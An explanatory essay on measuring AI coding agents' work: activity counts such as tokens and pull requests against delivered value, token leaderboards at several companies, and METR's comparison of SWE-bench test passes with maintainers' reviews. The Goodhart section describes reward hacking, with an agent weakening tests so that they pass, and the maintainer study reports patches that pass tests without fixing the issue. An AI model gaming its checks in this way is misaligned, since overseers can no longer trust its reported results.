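# Activity Metrics and Delivered Value in Judging AI Agents at Work

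## What activity metrics count and what delivered value means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, such as reading files, running commands or searching the web. Companies now give agents a large share of their programming and some of their research, customer service and office work. The most readily available figures on this work are activity metrics, which count effort or intermediate products, such as lines of code, closed tasks or tokens (the small units of text by which suppliers measure and price a model's use). Companies want to know the delivered value, which is what the work is worth to the people who use it, after all costs and compared with what would have happened without the agent. Activity and value often rise together, but activity that raises a count without adding value is busywork.

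### From request to use

Suppose a customer of an accounting service asks for a small software change, a button that exports invoices to a spreadsheet. An engineer writes a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language, and an agent writes the code and some tests, short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. The agent saves its edits as a commit, a recorded bundle of changes, and opens a pull request, a proposal to add those changes to the main codebase. A maintainer, the person responsible for that codebase, reviews the proposal and either merges it or sends it back. If the maintainer merges it, the button goes out to customers in a release some days later, and they may or may not use it.

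| Step | What a company can count |
|---|---|
| Request | requests, days waiting |
| Prompt | sessions, prompts, minutes of active use |
| Code | tokens, computing cost, lines added and removed, edits accepted |
| Tests | tests written, share that pass |
| Commit | commits |
| Pull request | pull requests opened |
| Review | comments, hours to approval, share sent back |
| Merge | pull requests and lines merged |
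| Release | releases, days from request to release |
| Use | customers who export invoices, support calls about exporting, renewals |

A company can collect the metrics in the upper rows of the table automatically. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has counters for sessions, tokens, cost, lines of code, accepted and rejected edits, commits, pull requests and active time, and the company only has to switch them on. Those counters don't track anything after a pull request is opened. To learn whether anybody exports an invoice, the company has to build the measurement into its own product and then wait for data.

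Research has a similar chain. Someone poses a question, an agent proposes hypotheses, writes and runs the code for an experiment, and writes up the result, and a person uses it to make a decision. Experiments, computing hours and pages are easy to count, but the value comes from the decision. A single run that leads a team to drop a hopeless project may be worth more than the hundred before it. The chain for a customer query is shorter, going from a message to a reply, a closed ticket, a solved problem and a customer who stays. Closed tickets are an unreliable measure of value because a ticket also closes when the customer gives up.

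Five things along these chains are worth distinguishing. Inputs are resources such as wages, tokens and computing. Activity is what people and agents do with them, such as prompts, edits, runs and replies. Output is the finished product, such as a merged change or a report. An outcome is a change in what users do, and value is what that change is worth. In 2023, Kent Beck, a programmer with forty years' experience, and Gergely Orosz, a former engineering manager, used the categories effort, output, outcome and impact. In their example, a new feature is the output, new customers getting stuck less often is the outcome, and the revenue and referrals that follow are the impact. They also class a closed support ticket as an outcome, but it seems to belong with output, because the company closes the ticket and the customer may well still have the problem.

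### Net delivered value

The definition of delivered value can be written as a subtraction:

*net delivered value = worth of what people use − costs of computing, prompting, review and rework − what the same people would have produced without the agent, net of its own costs*

Rework is later effort that goes into correcting, reverting or replacing the work. The last term is the counterfactual.

Using invented numbers, suppose the invoice button is worth $2,000 to the accounting company over its life, through renewals and avoided support calls. The agent uses $40 of computing. Staff time costs $100 an hour, and the button takes one hour of prompting, two of review and, a month later, one of rework. That leaves $1,560. Without the agent, an engineer would have spent ten hours writing the same button by hand, with the same two hours of review, leaving $800. The agent's net delivered value is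 the difference, $760.

If customers never use the button, and nobody would have built it without an agent, net delivered value falls to minus $440, but every count from prompt to release stays the same.

Even the $760 assumes that staff spent the eight hours they saved on something worth at least their wage. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and could not tell from their answers whether the saved time went to more engineering, checking the output of its model Claude, or something outside work. The counterfactual is even harder to determine because nobody can observe it, so a researcher has to estimate it, for example by withholding the agent at random or comparing similar people.

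### Why hours saved can exceed value

Suppose an agent takes ten minutes to build a dashboard that would take a person ten hours. The dashboard works, and the head of sales looks at it now and then, but nobody in the company would have paid more than one hour's wage for it. A time log shows a sixtyfold speed-up and nearly ten hours saved. The company didn't save those hours, because it would never have paid someone to spend them on this dashboard. The dashboard is worth at most one hour's wage, before subtracting the cost of prompting, checking and tokens.

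METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, put the point in general form in a note that May. Its subject is uplift, the factor by which AI raises a person's output or speed, and it compares three ways of measuring it:

*uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks*

Old tasks are those a person would do in a day without AI, and new tasks are those the same person chooses to do in a day with AI. In METR's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests, an hour on each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents, so the engineer now finishes four documents and eight pull requests in a day. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. The gain in value lies between these two figures.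 If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, the gain is 41%.

The range widens as the speed-up grows. With pull requests that used to take five hours and now take one, the three figures are 67%, 124% and 200%. Measuring on old tasks misses the benefit of shifting towards work that has become faster. Measuring on new tasks overstates the benefit, because it counts that work at the time it used to take, as if the engineer would have done it anyway. This ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. METR notes that the ordering can reverse if they misjudge.

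METR (2026), a February analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven staff members, used a language model to estimate how long the work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the true gain. These estimates can include what METR staff call "Cadillac tasks", jobs that somebody does only because AI made them easy. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests and judged that 3.5 of them would not have existed without AI. Those made up about 47% of that person's estimated human time. This is one person's work, but it shows how much of a time-saved figure can come from jobs nobody had planned to do.

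A larger sample gives a similar result. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Neither estimate is very reliable, because both are self-reported and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. The gap between them is more believable, because the same people answered both questions and their enthusiasm for their tools would affect both answers.

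Work that would not have been done without AI can still be valuable. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work fell into this category. They listed nice-to-have dashboards, but also documentation, testing and fixes for small faults that had annoyed people for months. All the value of such work is a gain, but whether the work is worthwhile depends on the effort it requires. Two product developers writing for O'Reilly in 2026 argue that the 27% brings burdens as well as benefits, because building now takes almost no effort while reviewing, testing and maintaining still do.

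### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that any pattern policymakers find in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes this remark in a discussion of how machines pursue goals. Most people know the idea as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated Goodhart's idea in 1996, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it a year later.

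With agents at work, a count can go wrong in three ways, only two of which need anyone to aim at it.

An activity count may have been a poor proxy from the start. In METR's transcript study, the lines of code that one staff member committed in a day explained only about 46% of the variation in the estimated human time for that day's tasks, and human time is itself only a proxy for value. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), summarising a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, describes a subtler problem, in which the count and the goal move together without one causing the other. For example, good teams may commit often because they work in small, careful steps, but ordering a careless team to commit more often will produce more commits without necessarily making its work more careful.

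People may also game the count. Beck describes how Facebook began surveying its developers and for about a year learned useful things. Then someone combined the answers into a single score to track trends. A year later the scores appeared in performance reviews, and a year after that they had become goals, with each director's score an average of the scores of the managers below. Managers began offering good ratings in return for a 5 on the survey. Each step was reasonable at the time, but by the end the company knew less than it had at the start. Token leaderboards, which rank staff by how much they use AI, encourage the same behaviour and can be gamed with less effort. Economists have a theory of why rewarding one of several tasks draws effort away from the others.

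The newest problem is that the agent itself may optimise the count. Training rewards a model for a measured result, and the model can learn to produce the measurement without the result, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent whose target is to pass every test can weaken the tests instead of fixing the code. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not study deliberate manipulation of this kind because models were not yet powerful enough for it, and warned that its results might not hold once they were. Coding agents now routinely edit the files that hold the tests. Asking staff to behave honestly or removing the count from their performance reviews does not stop an agent from manipulating it.

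### Lines of code and the McKinsey dispute

Managers were counting lines of code long before AI agents wrote any. MacTrast's *Amazing Apple Anecdote* reprints a story set in 1982 by Andy Hertzfeld, an early Apple programmer. Managers on the Lisa computer wanted every engineer to submit a form each Friday that included the number of lines of code they had written that week. Bill Atkinson entered minus 2,000 because he had just rewritten part of the graphics code, making it faster and about 2,000 lines shorter.

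The argument came back in August 2023, when the consultancy McKinsey published *Yes, you can measure software developer productivity*, as the trade publication LeadDev recounted that autumn. McKinsey added four measures to two existing sets. DORA, from a Google research team, covers things like how often a team deploys new code. SPACE, from GitHub and Microsoft Research, adds developers' well-being and collaboration. McKinsey's four were the share of time developers spend on coding, building and basic testing; a survey score that compares a company with its peers; an analysis of what each person contributes to the team's list of tasks; and a score for skills.

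Beck and Orosz replied that nearly all the additions measured effort or output. They argued that measures taken earlier in the chain from effort to profit are easier to collect but more likely to be gamed. Profit gives everyone the same aim, but nobody can say how much each person contributed to it. In a later newsletter, Beck dismissed lines of code, pull requests and hours worked as measures taken "too early in the chain of delivering value".

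McKinsey and its critics disagreed less than their tone suggests. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding*, a critical survey from May 2026, says McKinsey proposed counting commits and pull requests. But McKinsey's article warns against simple counts of lines or commits because, as Beck also argues, developers would submit smaller changes more often. The criticism does apply to coding time. McKinsey writes approvingly of a company that found its most talented developers were spending too long in design sessions and rearranged their roles so that they could code. That may have been right, but if those sessions had been stopping the company from building the wrong thing, the change increased coding time and reduced value. Coding time rises in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Coding is also the part of the job that agents have since made much easier.

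McKinsey did report outcomes, including 20 to 30% fewer customer-reported defects, but without a comparison group. Beck and Orosz offered measures that suit teams better than individuals, such as pleasing a customer at least once a week. The second half of their reply discussed the dangers of measuring only outcomes and impact.

### What the counts are good for

Activity metrics are easy to collect, because the software produces them as a by-product, and they are available quickly. Anthropic's dashboard for Claude Code usually shows new data within a day, and GitHub's for its coding assistant Copilot within two, whereas a change in renewals may take a year to show. The metrics are useful for tracking adoption. A company that pays for a thousand licences should know if only two hundred people use them, and a sudden drop in daily users may mean that somebody broke a configuration file. Activity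 metrics also measure cost directly, since token spending is one of the terms needed to calculate net delivered value.

The same counts become a problem when a supplier offers them as proof of return. Anthropic's guide recommends its figures on merged pull requests and lines to "demonstrate ROI" (return on investment) and calls them deliberately conservative. The figures are conservative about which lines came from Claude, but less so about what those lines were worth. A merged pull request is included in the Claude Code total if it contains a single line from the agent, and the separate count of accepted lines does not fall if someone later deletes them.

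GitHub's dashboard has an "adoption multiplier", the number of pull requests that engaged users merge divided by the number that passive users merge. If engaged users average twenty a month and passive users ten, the multiplier is two. In its notes on interpreting the figure, GitHub cautions that these are different people, whose seniority and projects may matter as much as Copilot does, and advises against treating the multiplier as a measure of productivity by itself. This selection effect, a bias that comes from who ends up in which group, can be large enough to matter. A two-year study of a large IT organisation by Viktoria Stray and colleagues, cited in *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding*, found that the developers who used Copilot had been more active than the others before it arrived.

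## Token leaderboards at Meta, Amazon and other companies

In the first half of 2026, several large technology companies pressed their engineers to use as many tokens as possible, and some ranked engineers by token use. The practice became known as "tokenmaxxing", and most of these companies had backed away from it by the autumn. An agent consumes tokens whether or not it produces anything people want, so a token ranking is an almost pure activity metric.

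### How the rankings spread

Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, traces the token leaderboard to Shopify, an e-commerce company that built one in 2025. Microsoft had one by January 2026, and senior people ranked surprisingly high on it. The top five included distinguished engineers, most of whom had written little code before, and the top twenty included vice-presidents who spent much of the day in meetings.

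By March some executives were treating token spending as a sign of a good engineer. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. This appears to be an annual sum, although some retellings make it monthly. Munis (2026), in *Meta just killed a dashboard that let employees compete*, quotes Huang a few days earlier imagining an "annual token budget" worth about half an engineer's base pay. Nvidia sells the chips that AI models run on, so it gains when other companies expect their engineers to spend this much.

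On 6 April The Information, a technology news site, reported that a Meta employee had built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude model. It covered more than 85,000 staff, listed the top 250 and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". Staff had used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user accounted for 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average. Munis puts that user's bill at $1.4 million, using a price of $5 per million tokens. At the same price, the total for all staff would be about $300 million. Orosz gets $900 million from Anthropic's prices and thinks a discount could bring it down to something above $100 million.

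Some staff left agents running for hours to raise their token counts, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. Engineers at Meta told Orosz that people near the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work, and one linked some service outages to careless AI-written code. Another suspected that Meta wanted the usage as training data for its next coding model. If that speculation is right, even pointless sessions had some value to the company.

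Meta took the leaderboard down two days after the report. The closing notice gave the leak of the leaderboard's data as the reason and didn't mention waste. The company also had an official token dashboard for software engineers. Token use was among hundreds of metrics in Meta's performance system, according to Long Yue's (2026) article *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

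### Padding at Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon

A fairly new Microsoft engineer told Orosz that they padded their token numbers to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI", not to win. The engineer asked agents questions that the documentation already answered, had them prototype features and then threw the results away, and slowed the work down by giving them jobs that would have been faster by hand.

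Salesforce set a minimum for spending on AI coding tools. An engineer there described a desktop widget that showed the minimum and updated each person's spending every 15 minutes. Orosz reports the minimum as $100 a month on Claude Code and $70 a month on Cursor, another coding tool. A second tool let anyone look up a colleague's spending. Some engineers used it to find the average and then spent slightly more, and some asked an agent to build products unrelated to their jobs. This is mostly one person's account, though the behaviour is what one would expect when people can see both the minimum and the average.

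In May, Amazon staff were using MeshClaw, an in-house program for building agents, to automate tasks that nobody needed, according to Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). gentic.news, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. A developer could meet that target with a single prompt, so it doesn't explain the needless tasks very well. A leaderboard called KiroRank and worry about managers explain more. Amazon said that usage would not count in performance evaluations, but Tom's Hardware reports that several employees believed managers were watching the figures anyway.

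Amazon closed KiroRank later that month. heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that it had begun with "good intentions" but that padding had raised costs. Halder's *Amazon Scraps AI Leaderboard After Employees Begin ‘Tokenmaxxing’* quotes Amazon as saying that the dashboard "was not a formal or approved tool". So employees, not executives, had built the rankings at both Meta and Amazon. Evidently, a number that staff can see may affect them as a target would, even if the company never set one, when they suspect that their managers can see it too.

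### Uber's budget

Uber, which also had an internal leaderboard, used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, as Fortune (2026) reported in May. This was partly due to bad forecasting. Willison (2026) points out that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, said the company might be shipping more, but that it was very hard to connect the usage statistics with, for example, 25% more useful features for customers.

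Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Some later accounts wrongly describe this as a single limit per employee, but someone who uses two tools can spend $3,000 a month.

### The case for leaderboards

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, gave the boldest defence, saying that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of the engineer's salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". He called this "easy money". If the cost of an engineer doubles and output rises five to ten times, each unit of output does cost 60 to 80% less. But Bosworth did not say how he had measured productivity, and his example was already his best engineer. Later in April he warned staff in a memo that token use was not in itself a measure of impact.

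A more modest argument is that leaderboards get people to try the tools. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (2026), by Evan Conaway of DORA, the Google research team whose delivery measures McKinsey built on, sets out this argument fairly. About 30% of the developers DORA surveyed had little or no trust in AI output, and a team can't benefit from tools it doesn't use. A ranking is a relatively harmless way to get hesitant people to experiment. It also helps managers find heavy users, who may have found methods worth teaching.

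Conaway nonetheless concludes that the harm outweighs the benefit. Besides gaming and cost, the article lists poorly reviewed code, fear for jobs, and developers who hide their best prompts from colleagues to stay ahead of them. The last of these matters most for the argument about learning, because skills spread less easily when a leaderboard makes people keep their methods secret. The evidence is thin, though, since Conaway relies mainly on press reports, a podcast and other people's essays. Neither Conaway nor the defenders had a comparison of teams with and without leaderboards.

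Shopify provides the strongest evidence in favour of token leaderboards, although that evidence comes from the company itself. Farhan Thawar, its head of engineering, checked what the top spenders were doing, which would have made it embarrassing to inflate token use. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. It also added "circuit breakers" that cut off a person's access when their spending jumps within a day. These caught both runaway agents and faults in Shopify's own systems.

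### How tokens relate to engineers' output

Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, reports in *AI Just Broke Your Engineering Metrics. Now What?* that the heaviest users of tokens use about ten times as many as the median developer and merge about twice as many pull requests. The token cost per merged pull request rises from $0.26 in the lowest tenth of users to about $25 in the highest.

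Even after a hundredfold rise, $25 is only fifteen minutes of staff time at the $100 an hour assumed for the invoice button, so the extra pull requests are cheap if they are useful. A better reason for doubt than the price is Jellyfish's report that much of the extra capacity goes into internal tools and prototypes with no direct link to the business. Jellyfish also has a product to sell, and its figures, like GitHub's multiplier, compare different people.

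Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, avoided the second problem by comparing engineers with themselves. They followed 404 engineers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, for five weeks in the summer of 2026 and compared each person's token use with their commits week by week. When an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, their commits rose by only about 10%. The study can't establish that the tokens caused the extra commits, but even if they did, a target that doubled everyone's token use would have produced little more code.

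Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, a week at the 90th percentile of token use consumed between 39 and 240 times as many tokens as one at the 10th. JetBrains had no spending target, so gaming is unlikely to explain the difference. The token count was a weak guide to output even though nobody had a reason to inflate it.

Much useful work doesn't appear in commits. In an anonymous company survey, technical staff reported using the agents for something other than coding in 89% of their evaluations, most often data analysis, brainstorming or research. Agarwal and colleagues therefore estimated how much token use was unrelated to the week's commits. Heavy-use weeks in which an engineer committed nothing account for 3% of all tokens. Extrapolating from how token use rises with commits gives about 39%, which is an upper limit because it includes the baseline token use of working with an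 agent at all. Even a precise figure would not measure waste, because some of that use may have been research that saved a project, and some an agent's failed attempts to fix a bug.

### Why agents use more tokens without doing better

Token leaderboards are misleading partly because an agent usually sends the model the whole conversation so far at each step, including every file it has read. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. After ten steps the agent has sent 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 20,000, or 110,000 tokens. After twenty steps the total is 420,000, so twice the steps use almost four times the tokens. An agent that finds a fault quickly and stops will therefore score far lower on a leaderboard than one that takes many unnecessary steps.

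Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, tested whether longer runs succeed more often. They ran eight models four times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests that check each fix. Token use on the same task differed by up to 30 times between runs, though the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. When they ranked each model's four attempts at a task by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off. Agents reopened and re-edited the same files more often in the expensive runs.

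The models also kept using tokens on tasks they could not complete. On the 100 tasks that all eight models failed, Kimi-K2 used about two million more tokens on average than on the 230 that all eight solved. For GPT-5, the difference was under half a million. A company that rewarded high token counts would reward staff for choosing the model that runs longer on tasks it cannot complete.

These models are now old, but newer ones show a similar pattern. *TokenCast*, a September 2026 study of token forecasting, compares six models on SWE-bench Verified under two harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage what it reads. The harness that used more tokens solved more tasks with two of the models and fewer with the other four. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 42% of tasks under the harness where its median use was 258,000 tokens, and 54% under the one where it was 471,000. Qwen3.8-27B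 did slightly better under the harness where it used 212,000 tokens than under the one where it used 526,000.

A company pays for tokens, but the token count doesn't measure what it got for its money. A prototype that leads a team to drop a bad idea can use the same number of tokens as one an engineer builds to look busy.

### Caps and the opposite mistake

Meta changed its guidance for engineers on 1 September to say that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact" (quoted in KIberblick, *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*, 2026). Managers are to consider the quality and speed of the work and the difficulty of the problems. Meta calls this a clarification and says it always judged staff on their contributions. Around the same time, it was encouraging staff to use its new agent platform, which Pearl's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages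 to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* (2026) describes as a mixed message.

Amazon moved towards "normalized deployments", which the Miami Herald describes as counting code that ships. Shipped code is a much closer measure of value than tokens, although customers may still ignore it. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in October Terk Terkowitz, an Amazon vice-president, called token counts "deeply flawed" in a memo to engineers. But Terkowitz also wrote that usage metrics "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and may inform performance discussions if managers use them with care. He suggested that managers ask the lightest users why they use AI so little and check whether the heaviest users are producing more. He called it "a finding, not a failing" when engineers find that AI doesn't help with their work, and said they should document the reasons.

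Other companies tried to save money. Microsoft introduced budget limits for its engineers, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*. Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said in August that the cost per token had fallen, partly because the company had changed its default model and was reusing stored prompts. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that Naga did not say whether total use had gone up or down. Macdonald's question about useful features can't be settled by a lower cost per token.

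Rewarding low token use would be as mistaken as rewarding high use. An engineer who wrote the invoice button by hand would use no tokens and rank first, even though the company would be better off if the engineer used the agent.

Caps have the same fault to a lesser degree. At JetBrains, the heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of all tokens, so a cap would mainly affect them. Yet by the same upper estimate, only 36% of their use was unrelated to commits, compared with about half for everyone else. A cap would therefore cut useful work along with useless work. Trimming what agents read can also increase spending. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing 38% of the tokens in tool output raised the bill by 7%, because the agent took extra steps trying to recover what was missing. They suggest recording which task each session served, so that a company can compare its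 spending with the task's outcome.

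## Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

A test result is more informative than a token count, because an agent usually has to write working code to pass a good set of tests. AI companies have therefore relied on test results to show how well their models program. For about two years, the standard figure was the score on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. METR consulted the projects' maintainers to check whether a score of 60%, for example, means that a model can fix 60% of such problems in practice.

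### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

Each problem begins with an issue, a report of a fault or a missing feature, from one of twelve open-source Python projects. A programmer has already fixed the issue and written tests for the fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but doesn't see the tests. The agent's changes to the code form a patch.

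A grading program then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. In one problem, a function in the algebra library SymPy crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the test checks that it now returns the right result. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the programmer's fix, so if one of them fails, the patch has broken something else. The patch counts as a solution only if every test passes.

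The "Verified" in SWE-bench Verified refers to a screening in 2024. Many problems in the original SWE-bench were unfair, so OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 problems from the benchmark. Three developers reviewed each problem, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. This removed 68% of the problems, and the final 500 came from the rest. Fewer than one in ten of those 500 would take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

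### The maintainer study

In March 2026, METR published a comparison of these grades with maintainers' decisions. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which produces documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. These three projects account for 95 of the 500 problems. The patches came from runs by Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on benchmarks. Five models wrote them: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

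The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, nearly all of which had passed the tests. They worked on GitHub, in private copies of their projects, and either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch, although some may have guessed from the style. It also made allowances for the agents by removing stray debugging files and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

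Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with their own past decisions, so a raw acceptance rate is hard to interpret. METR therefore mixed in 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had once merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this as the score of a perfect programmer and adjusts the models' scores accordingly:

*adjusted score = share of AI patches accepted ÷ share of human patches accepted*

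A model with a raw score of 34% gets an adjusted score of 0.34 ÷ 0.68, or 50%. The automated grades need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated ones (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

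The adjustment is rough because it rests on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and a raw 34% would adjust to 62% at the low end of that range and 42% at the high end. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. But even an acceptance rate of 55% would leave a gap of about 16 points.

Dividing by 68% also corrects for good patches that maintainers reject by chance, but not for bad patches that they accept by chance. If they accept one bad patch in ten, a raw score of 34% means that about 41% of the patches are good, not 50%, so the correction makes the agents look better than they are. But the human patches had been reviewed and revised before the projects merged them, and a maintainer might have recognised a few, which makes the agents look worse.

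### Why maintainers rejected patches

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch. The mildest was poor code quality, such as long-winded code or disregard for the project's conventions. A more serious one was that the patch damaged other parts of the project. The most serious was that the patch didn't fix the issue, even though it had passed every test written for it.

The mix of reasons for failure varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

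LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) quotes a developer whose own experience matched the study, but Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer at the software company Azul, told LeadDev that quality is largely a matter of a maintainer's opinion. He has a point, since the maintainers rejected almost a third of the code that their own projects had once merged. But METR also asked them how close each patch was to being acceptable, and they put about 85% of the human patches at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted every patch that reached that 80% mark as a success, the agents' scores were still only about half of what they were on the tests, so fussiness about finishing touches can't explain most of the gap.

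A rejected patch can still save work, and METR tried to estimate how much in a smaller comparison the year before, *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects and passed the human programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. The staff estimated that fixing each of these four would take a person 26 minutes on average. The original programmers had needed 1.3 hours for a typical issue, so the agent had done perhaps two-thirds of the work.

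Those estimates are very rough, and no maintainer took part. The human solutions averaged more than 500 changed lines in the 2025 comparison and about 17 in the later study. Longer patches have more places to go wrong, so the two studies don't show a rise from zero to half within a year.

### One attempt, older models

The biggest limitation of the maintainer study is that each agent had only one attempt. Programmers normally revise a patch after reviewers comment on it, and agents can do the same. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions might solve many of the quality problems. The review was also less realistic because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' automated checks and the issues were years old.

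METR found some evidence that the gap was widening, with the maintainers' scores rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones. The standard error is 5.5 points, so this could easily be chance. Without GPT-5, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap was narrowing in scikit-learn but widening by more than 20 points a year in the other two projects. Five models and three projects are too few to establish a trend.

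The newest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the study's four researchers, said AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap closes quickly. METR calculated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but only 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. METR calls this a sevenfold overstatement. At Becker's pace, a sevenfold gap would close in 8 to 17 months. The newest models might therefore already satisfy maintainers on tasks where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could satisfy only the tests, if the skills maintainers look for have improved as fast as their other capabilities.

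The closest thing to a repeat of the study with newer models is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. The maintainers also listed the faults that would make them refuse a patch, and a patch with any of these faults scores zero. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model when the benchmark launched in June, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

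In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 kept sending the first line of each long warning through the function and the remaining lines directly to the screen. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the screen output can't detect the fault. But if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning will end up there, so a maintainer who expects to change the code has good reason to object.

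Anthropic's next model, Claude Fable 5, more than doubled the score on Cognition's hardest tasks, reaching 29.3% according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified that also grades by tests. The difference between the two scores is not another measurement of the gap METR found, because the tasks are different and Cognition chose its own for their difficulty. Cognition also sells a coding agent, and a language model does part of the grading on its benchmark. The benchmark now has a version 2.0, which Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists separately. These results support the conclusion that newer models were improving quickly at writing code to maintainers' standards but still often fell short on hard tasks in mid-2026.

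### Tests that reject good code

Tests can also fail correct patches. Partly for this reason, OpenAI announced a month before METR's study that it would no longer report scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems.

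The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that only one way of writing the solution could pass. In one problem, the agent had to make a diagram tool use the data types that programmers note in their code. The tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct patch fails if it calls the function anything else. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for more than the issue described. One human fix corrected three separate faults in a SymPy function, and its tests check all three, but the agent receives a description of only one.

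The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that o3 found hard, where flawed tests are bound to be more common. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500, which is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10%. OpenAI didn't audit the remaining 362 problems.

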